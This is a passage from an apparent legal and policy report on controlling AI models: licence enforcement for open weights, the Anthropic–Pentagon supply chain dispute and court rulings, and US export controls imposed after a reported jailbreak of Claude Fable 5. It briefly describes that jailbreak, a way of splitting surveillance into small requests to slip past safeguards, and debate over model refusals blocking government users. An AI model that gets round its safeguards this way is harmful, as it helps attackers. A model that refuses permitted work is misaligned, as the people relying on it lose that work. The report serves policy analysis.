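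The developer's position may be better in the UK. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects some works that a computer generates without a human author, and gives the copyright to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them. A court would still have to decide whether a file of weights is a literary work and whether it is original. The government has also consulted on abolishing this protection. A developer that relies on copyright to control a dangerous model is therefore taking a considerable legal risk in either country.

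### What a contract can do without copyright

Without copyright, a licensor has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's website probably did, but someone who got Llama from a friend, or found a modified version with no licence attached, could argue that they never agreed. Meta's agreement treats use of the model as acceptance, but a court may not enforce this against a person who had no notice of the terms.

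US federal law can also override a contract claim that merely recreates the rights copyright would have given. Henderson and Lemley think this threatens bans on competing models more than restrictions on harmful use. A ban on malware regulates conduct instead of copying, so it is easier to distinguish from a copyright claim. The terms that matter most for dangerous capabilities may therefore be the ones a court is most willing to enforce, which partly helps the safety argument.

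Even a successful claim may achieve little for the licensor. Contract damages normally cover only the claimant's own loss, and Meta would lose little money if someone used a free copy of Llama to attack a hospital. An injunction ordering the attacker to stop would be more useful, but Meta would first have to identify the attacker. Someone already breaking criminal law is also unlikely to obey a licence.

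The hospital would generally have no claim under the licence. California law governs the Llama agreement, and it allows an outsider to enforce a contract only if, among other conditions, benefiting that outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties. A ban on malware arguably exists partly to protect victims, but a general list of forbidden uses gives the hospital a weak case. Under RAIL's pass-on rule, if a company publishes a modified model and a customer misuses it, the company may have the clearest contract claim against that customer but no commercial reason to pursue it.

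Despite the disclaimers in Llama's licence, the hospital could sue the attacker, or argue that the developer was negligent in publishing the weights. The licensee must indemnify Meta against such claims, but Meta can't collect from an attacker it can't identify. The indemnity is also missing from the list of clauses that survive termination, so ending the licence might weaken Meta's claim to it.

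### The record of enforcement

Henderson and Lemley found many violations of AI companies' terms but no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over them. Developers had suspended some accounts, which they can do only when they host the model. The survey dates from 2024, and developers may have settled disputes privately.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face took down models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. In one public explanation, Hugging Face staff cited section 4 of the underlying project's licence. The enforcement came from the website rather than the licensor and did not concern dangerous capabilities, but it suggests that use restrictions can help a host that wants a published reason to remove something.

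A more serious violation had no comparable result. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military use. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and against its policy. But Meta could not switch off a model running on someone else's computers, and a Californian judgment would have been hard to enforce against the Chinese army.

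Use restrictions may still influence companies that employ lawyers and care about their reputations. A bank will probably read the Llama policy before deploying the model, and may avoid a use that its lawyers consider doubtful. That has some value, although banks are less likely to misuse the model than some other users.

### Restrictions disappear as people republish models

Users can't knowingly comply with a restriction unless they know it exists. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5 per cent of cases where a model was built into an application, the developer removed restrictive clauses by releasing the application under a permissive licence. For example, a developer might build a chatbot on a RAIL model and publish the whole project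 under the MIT licence. Someone who downloads the chatbot may then not know that the original licence forbids certain uses.

Developers also drop restrictions when they turn one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about 2 million models on Hugging Face and found 162 types of licence. It ranked the licences so that 84 per cent of the changes from a parent model to its descendant went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. Seven of the first eight places went to commercial or otherwise restrictive licences, chiefly versions of Llama's, Google's older Gemma terms and OpenRAIL, so models tended to move away from them. The 84 per cent figure covers only descendants whose licence differs from their parent's, and many keep the same licence.

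Many of these changes probably breach the original terms. The Llama and Gemma licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to include the original agreement. A developer cannot grant rights it never had, so a false MIT label does not cancel Meta's claims. But the label gives the next user a good argument that they never agreed to the restrictions, which matters a great deal if the licensor can sue only for breach of contract.

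Most developers who do this are probably careless, and they have little reason to take more care. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of being sued. The pressure affects licensors too. Willison, a software developer, wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability now that strong models were available with fewer conditions. Republishing a model can also add restrictions. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* offers the MIT-licensed model under NVIDIA's own agreement, as permissive licences allow.

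Better software could correct some of the licence labels. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares nearly 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications. This would help a company that wants to comply, but it would not reveal whether someone is using a correctly labelled model to write malware.

### The case for withholding some weights

A licence offers so little protection after release that the decision whether to publish the weights at all matters more. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that some future models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. They accept that openness has brought large net benefits for most software and AI. With ordinary software, publishing the code tends to help defenders, because many people can find and fix its flaws.

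They expect highly capable models to favour attackers more, for several reasons. Attackers can remove a published model's safeguards and train it to do new harmful things. Studying the model also shows them weaknesses they might otherwise have missed. Defenders need more time and money to research a flaw in a model, and the fix is often difficult. Even when a fix exists, the developer cannot make everyone install it, and malicious users will prefer the old version.

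Seger and colleagues recommend that developers test what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, since testing the original version may miss the danger. They also want developers and standard-setters to agree on which components are safe to release, and governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. Meanwhile, developers could give researchers and auditors controlled access, or release a model in stages and watch for problems. A model that is too dangerous to release now might become safe to release later, once society has better defences.

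These alternatives lose some of the benefits of openness. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers need not send patient records to anyone. A researcher can examine an open model without the developer's approval, and a small security firm that Anthropic has rejected can use one to test its clients' systems. Under controlled access, the developer decides how much of this to allow.

### The case for monitoring

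NTIA received 332 public comments before it published its report in July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that it would never need to. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, set thresholds for action, and be ready to limit access if the danger grew. One of the indicators it proposed was the delay between a capability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in open ones.

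Like DeepMind when it assessed AlphaFold 3, NTIA focused on how much risk open weights added beyond what people could already do with other technology, including closed models. It also recognised that open models reduce the power of a few large developers and let people with less money take part in research. It was reluctant to give up these benefits on the basis of predictions.

NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might reveal the evidence to justify a restriction only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. If that model was open, the government would be too late to restrict it.

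### What has changed since 2024

The delay that NTIA wanted to measure has become short for some cyber skills. GLM-5.3 matched the closed models on CyberGym in August 2026, four months after Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. GLM-5.3 was still well behind on writing exploits, which is closer to what an attacker needs. NTIA said the government should be ready to act on this kind of evidence, and it makes the case for withholding some models much stronger than it was in 2023.

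The American government now has less control over open models. In July 2026 the five models with the most weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). An American ban on publishing dangerous weights would not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai, and it might leave American defenders with fewer domestic models while attackers downloaded a Chinese one. The government could forbid American cloud companies from hosting a particular model. That would make the model less convenient to use but would not remove it from the internet.

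Z.ai's delay shows that a Chinese developer may accept some of the responsibility voluntarily, and that staged release is possible even for a company whose business depends partly on openness. The delay was too short to repair the flaws that Z.ai itself had listed. A delay of several months would fit Seger and colleagues' proposal better, especially if Z.ai let outside testers retrain the model to see what it could do without its safeguards. But Z.ai would lose customers if Moonshot or another competitor released a similar model first, so developers would accept a longer delay more readily if their rivals agreed to the same one.

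## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a customer that rejected the licensor's limits

Unlike Z.ai, which doesn't know most of the people who download GLM-5.3, Anthropic knew its customer well. It supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Pentagon had been working under Anthropic's usage limits, and in late 2025 it asked the company to remove them. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and two federal courts have since reached different results on whether it could.

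### What the contract allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. That July, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history.

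Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

These were field-of-use limits, and Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing them. Once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The system gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can monitor Mythos because it hosts that model, but it had no way to detect uses of Claude Gov that its policy prohibited.

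### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

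Anthropic's chief executive explained the two remaining exceptions in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He accepted that they might one day be vital to national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help make them more reliable.

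Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

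These threats are less contradictory than Amodei claimed. He said one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential, but a buyer can need a product and distrust its supplier. An email from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, is harder to explain. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract that "we are very close here".

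### What the designation did

President Trump announced on 27 February that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from selling computing power to Anthropic.

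The formal orders that followed in March were narrower. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, as Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, assured them. A government lawyer later told the California court that the broader ban was "no longer in case", according to Lawfare. But civilian agencies had already acted on the president's order. The Treasury, for example, had stopped using Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access.

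Anthropic told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government still kept working with the company. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, officials also began discussing how to use Mythos to protect critical software, and news reports said the National Security Agency had started using it.

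### Why two courts reached different results

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

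Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under section 3252 on 27 August. She held that the company did not meet the statute's definition and that the Pentagon had broken the statute's procedural rules. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but its lawyers retreated from that argument when the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

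The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the 2018 act on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these refusals had already blocked government users. In his view, a supplier that builds its own restrictions into a product manipulates how the product works, even if its motives are good. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

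There is some evidence for that fear, but not much. Claude once refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to it.

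The courts also drew different conclusions about what Anthropic could do in future. A deployed Claude model does not change, so Anthropic cannot weaken it during a war. But the Pentagon will eventually want a newer model, and Anthropic could train that one to refuse more. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, which should catch most such changes. Tests cannot cover every situation, however, and a rare refusal in combat could lead to deaths.

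Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the 2018 act does not require a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That explains why the courts read the two statutes differently, but not why they disagreed over free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The Pentagon's own memo supports both judges. In it, the Pentagon wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms of service, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

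The wording of the 2018 act is also hard to interpret. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling.

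The majority's reading could apply to many companies besides Anthropic, because leading developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. Suppliers would then have to rely mainly on the act's other conditions, which require the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

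### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons for it afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

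The September ruling affects every company that sells AI to the military. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. When he wrote on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision, so the designation under the 2018 act remained in force and the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

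### The Pentagon's case

An elected government answers to voters, Congress and the courts for how it uses force, while a software company answers mainly to its owners. If Congress has allowed a form of surveillance or a type of weapon, a supplier that forbids it overrules a democratic decision. The Pentagon also buys from thousands of suppliers, and if each one added its own moral conditions, commanders would have to check dozens of contracts before acting on a lawful order.

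Contractual limits can also be uncertain in an emergency. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a missile defence system that depended on someone answering the phone might not respond in time.

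The argument extends to contractors, because any limits they accept also affect the Pentagon. If an arms manufacturer built a targeting system on Claude, Anthropic's restrictions would apply to the Pentagon's use of it. Michael made this point on CNBC on 20 November, when he asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record, so he may have been describing the company's general terms.

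### Anthropic's case

Licensors often limit use, as the Broad Institute did when it banned gene drives in its licenses. A customer that dislikes the limits can buy from someone else, and Anthropic said repeatedly that the Pentagon was free to do so. Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier and to keep Claude available at nominal cost in the meantime. He also denied wanting any part in operational decisions, and distinguished a general exclusion agreed in advance from an objection to a particular mission.

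A developer may also know more than its customer about how a model fails. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A carmaker that believes its brakes will fail above a certain speed should say so, and few people would blame it for refusing to sell the car for racing.

That argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Whether Claude can identify a target reliably is a technical question, and Anthropic's tests are relevant evidence. Anthropic also made a technical argument about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main objection was that the law permits too much surveillance. Many people would agree with that objection, but in a democracy they would normally take it to Congress.

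Both sides have good arguments, and these conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Pentagon's arguments explain why it might refuse to buy a restricted model or forbid contractors to use one in weapons, and Lin and Amodei both accepted that it could choose its suppliers. But the arguments do not explain why contractors on unrelated military projects, such as payroll software, should also have to stop using Claude. The Pentagon could have limited the exclusion to systems where a refusal would be dangerous, and Lin found nothing in its records about which less intrusive measures it had considered.

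### How "lawful use" differs from a ban

The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI as its relationship with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a message to his staff. After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. For that reason, and because he was attacking a competitor, his description is weak evidence about the deal. By his account, OpenAI later described the announcement as confusing.

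Hegseth's January policy covers OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, so any AI contract they sign with the Pentagon should contain the same provision. He told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. RUSI observes that their employers mostly stayed quiet and pursued their own government deals.

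A supplier that agrees to allow all lawful uses can still train its model to refuse some requests or add filters around it. These measures protect less than a ban in some ways and more in others.

| | Contractual ban | Any lawful use | Any lawful use, with technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a use is allowed | The supplier and the customer, in advance | The government, subject to the courts | The government, though the model may still refuse |
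| What prevents a use that the supplier opposes | The customer's willingness to keep its promise | Nothing, if the use is lawful | The safeguard, if it recognises the use |
| What the supplier can do about that use | End the contract or sue, if it finds out | Decline to renew the contract | Strengthen the next model, if the contract allows it |

If an agency legally bought location records for millions of Americans and asked a model to find everyone who attended a protest, Anthropic's ban would probably cover the request, while a lawful-use clause would permit it unless some other law forbade it. A technical safeguard might miss it if the agency split the work into thousands of small requests to match one list with another. Weapons raise a similar problem, because when a model labels an object in a photograph as a tank, its input may not show whether a person will check the label before a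 missile launches.

When a safeguard recognises a forbidden use, it works immediately and doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. But the September ruling makes safeguards legally risky for suppliers, because the majority was worried by restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude. A company could accept the Pentagon's wording, train its model to refuse certain targeting requests, and still fit the majority's definition of a supply chain risk. The company would be safer if the contract listed the refusals the Pentagon had accepted.

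### The civilian clause and the right to revoke

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed its own AI contract clause in 2026. It had agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude Gov to all three branches, then suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi service after Trump's announcement. A standard GSA clause would extend the dispute over vendor restrictions to agencies that deal with taxes, benefits and immigration.

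In any clause of this kind, the wording on revocation matters as much as the list of permitted uses. If the licence is irrevocable, the developer cannot end it when an agency breaks the terms and can at most claim damages, which would probably be small. An agency that holds the weights could keep using the model indefinitely. An agency with hosted access would also need the developer to promise to keep the servers running, because permission to use a model does not by itself oblige anyone to supply it.

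A clause that forbids vendor restrictions should also distinguish between a usage policy and a model's training. A company can delete a sentence from its policy in a day, but removing a refusal that a model has learned may require a new model, which might also be more willing to help an employee misuse it.

### Who answers if the supplier gives up its limits

If a supplier accepts all lawful uses and gives up the right to suspend service, the government takes over most of the decisions. Its lawyers determine whether a use is legal, its engineers test whether the model is fit for the task, and its officers decide how closely people supervise the system. The supplier is still responsible for designing the model carefully, delivering what it promised, and describing its tests honestly. The supplier would also be wise to warn the government about failures it knows of.

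Anthropic would have given up less than either side implied, because it could not see or stop forbidden uses of Claude Gov anyway. Its ban worked only if Pentagon officials obeyed it. Many probably would have, since a government lawyer or a worried employee could cite a written prohibition. The company could also refuse to supply the next model, unless a contract or the Defense Production Act compelled it to continue.

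People harmed by a military system may have nobody to sue. The US government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has agreed to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims, but not those that arise abroad, arise from combat in wartime, or challenge an official's policy judgement. If an autonomous drone running on an AI model struck a family's car in another country after mistaking it for a military vehicle, the family could not claim compensation under the act. American soldiers also generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service.

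The family might sue the supplier instead. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter because he could not open its escape hatch. In that case, the US Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence against claims over defective designs. The defence requires that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment matched them, and that the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. A developer that sells the Pentagon a general-purpose model may have trouble meeting the specifications requirement. A model built to the Pentagon's detailed requirements would fit the defence better.

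Anthropic's warnings that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons would help it meet the last condition. They would also show that the Pentagon knew of the danger, but that would not help the family if the government was immune. A supplier that stayed silent to keep its contract would be in a weaker position.

People subjected to mass surveillance may never find out that an agency has secretly searched their records. Even if they did, they ordinarily could not have sued under Anthropic's ban on it, so the ban could have protected them only by preventing the surveillance.

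## The US export licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon after the company refused to drop its remaining limits on how the military could use Claude. In June the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason, because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. It imposed, relaxed and lifted the controls in three letters to Anthropic, without publishing a rule.

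### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the first letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after launching the two models. The company had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's employees.

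Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice. The law firm Spencer Fane says the company had about 90 minutes to comply (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). By midnight both models were off worldwide, even for American users, whom the letter did not restrict.

This explanation is convincing for Fable, which was open to the public. A subscriber gives a company an email address and a payment card, neither of which proves nationality. Mythos went only to a small group of vetted partners, and Anthropic could have asked them about their staff. But a large security team usually includes some foreign nationals, and each partner would have had to identify them and lock them out that evening.

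### What Amazon found

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's.

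Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only spoken evidence of a technique that consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

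Spencer Fane adds that the Amazon researchers also produced code showing how to exploit flaws, which is closer to what an attacker needs. But it says Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could also reproduce these results, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis.

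The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was, although much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. The government has not published its evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request to fix the model, and no independent evidence settles the question.

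The government was also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An export control suits this concern better than it suits the jailbreak, because the concern is about who received the technology. But it would have justified removing one partner rather than every foreign user.

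### The letters of 26 and 30 June

In the second letter, Lutnick exempted the organisations on a list called Annex A from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

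For the next few days, Commerce decided which organisations could use Mythos without a licence. Anthropic still owned the model and ran the servers, but it could not restore access for a foreign partner not listed in Annex A unless the government agreed.

The second letter left the restrictions on Fable in place, so the public still could not use the version with strong safeguards, even though approved organisations could use Mythos, which had fewer. One reason to treat the two differently is that a jailbreak of Fable would give an anonymous member of the public access to the abilities behind Mythos, whereas Annex A named everyone who could use Mythos directly.

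Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing his department's assessment of the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the technology would reach the wrong users. Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on how it released current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

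But Lutnick also wrote that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no promise of a hearing or an appeal for Anthropic. The firm represented a customer that sued over the first letter, so it is not neutral, but the passages that news organisations have quoted support its reading.

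### How an "is-informed" letter works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations govern American companies' exports of items with both civilian and military uses. BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also privately send one company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once and requires a licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

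The June letter relied on the concept of a "deemed export". Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa opened a controlled file in a San Francisco office, that would count as the company exporting the file to Canada. US permanent residents are not considered foreign persons for this purpose.

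Lutnick cited two powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

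The second power does not fit the order well. Its purpose is to keep technology from the intelligence services of listed countries, but the letter also barred people with no link to those services, such as a schoolteacher in Ottawa. The government could reply that a country-by-country ban would not stop a Chinese intelligence officer who opened an account under a Canadian name and lied about their location. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service with military value. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the power this way.

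Six days after the letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned Commerce's use of the first power. They asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the next part of section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They also asked what evidence he had of a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard.

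Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review of the decision to require a licence, and said that is-informed letters did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments do help to review export licence applications, and would have helped to review Anthropic's had it applied.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even if Commerce has the authority to control an AI model, it has to show that Anthropic exported one. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control. The first is the weights, which are the easiest to treat as technology under the existing rules. But a customer who uses Claude over a network never receives the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. It might also have kept the company from using some of the researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak.

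The government may also have wanted to control the models' output. The EAR defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for building a regulated hacking tool could meet that definition. This theory avoids the problem of the weights, because users do receive the output. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their output would help someone build.

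In practice, the letter cut off access to the running model, which contradicted Commerce's earlier position. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software in the cloud as outside export control, provided the customer received no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when the letter went out.

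Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds further difficulties in the meaning of "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a foreign person's potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable to check a contract learns nothing about the model's weights or design. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

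Commerce's most promising reply is that a foreign laboratory could gain much of the model's ability through distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of using. If that happens, it seems artificial to insist that Anthropic transferred nothing. But distillation takes a great many requests, so the argument supports controls on bulk collection better than a ban on a single question. And if sharing object code does not count as a release just because someone might reverse-engineer it, it is hard to see why giving access to a chatbot should count as one just because someone might distil it.

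In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that Commerce did not already have this power. The bill is good evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. Even if the bill had become law, Commerce would still have had to show that Fable was a controlled item.

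Commerce had no published category for such models either. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had added model weights to the list of controlled items in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it was rescinding the rule. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that developers of open-weight models had also avoided export restrictions, because nobody can contain a file once it is published. Commerce was therefore claiming authority over a model whose developer could monitor its users and cut off their access, while anyone abroad could download the weights of an open-weight rival.

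### Legion LegalTech v. United States

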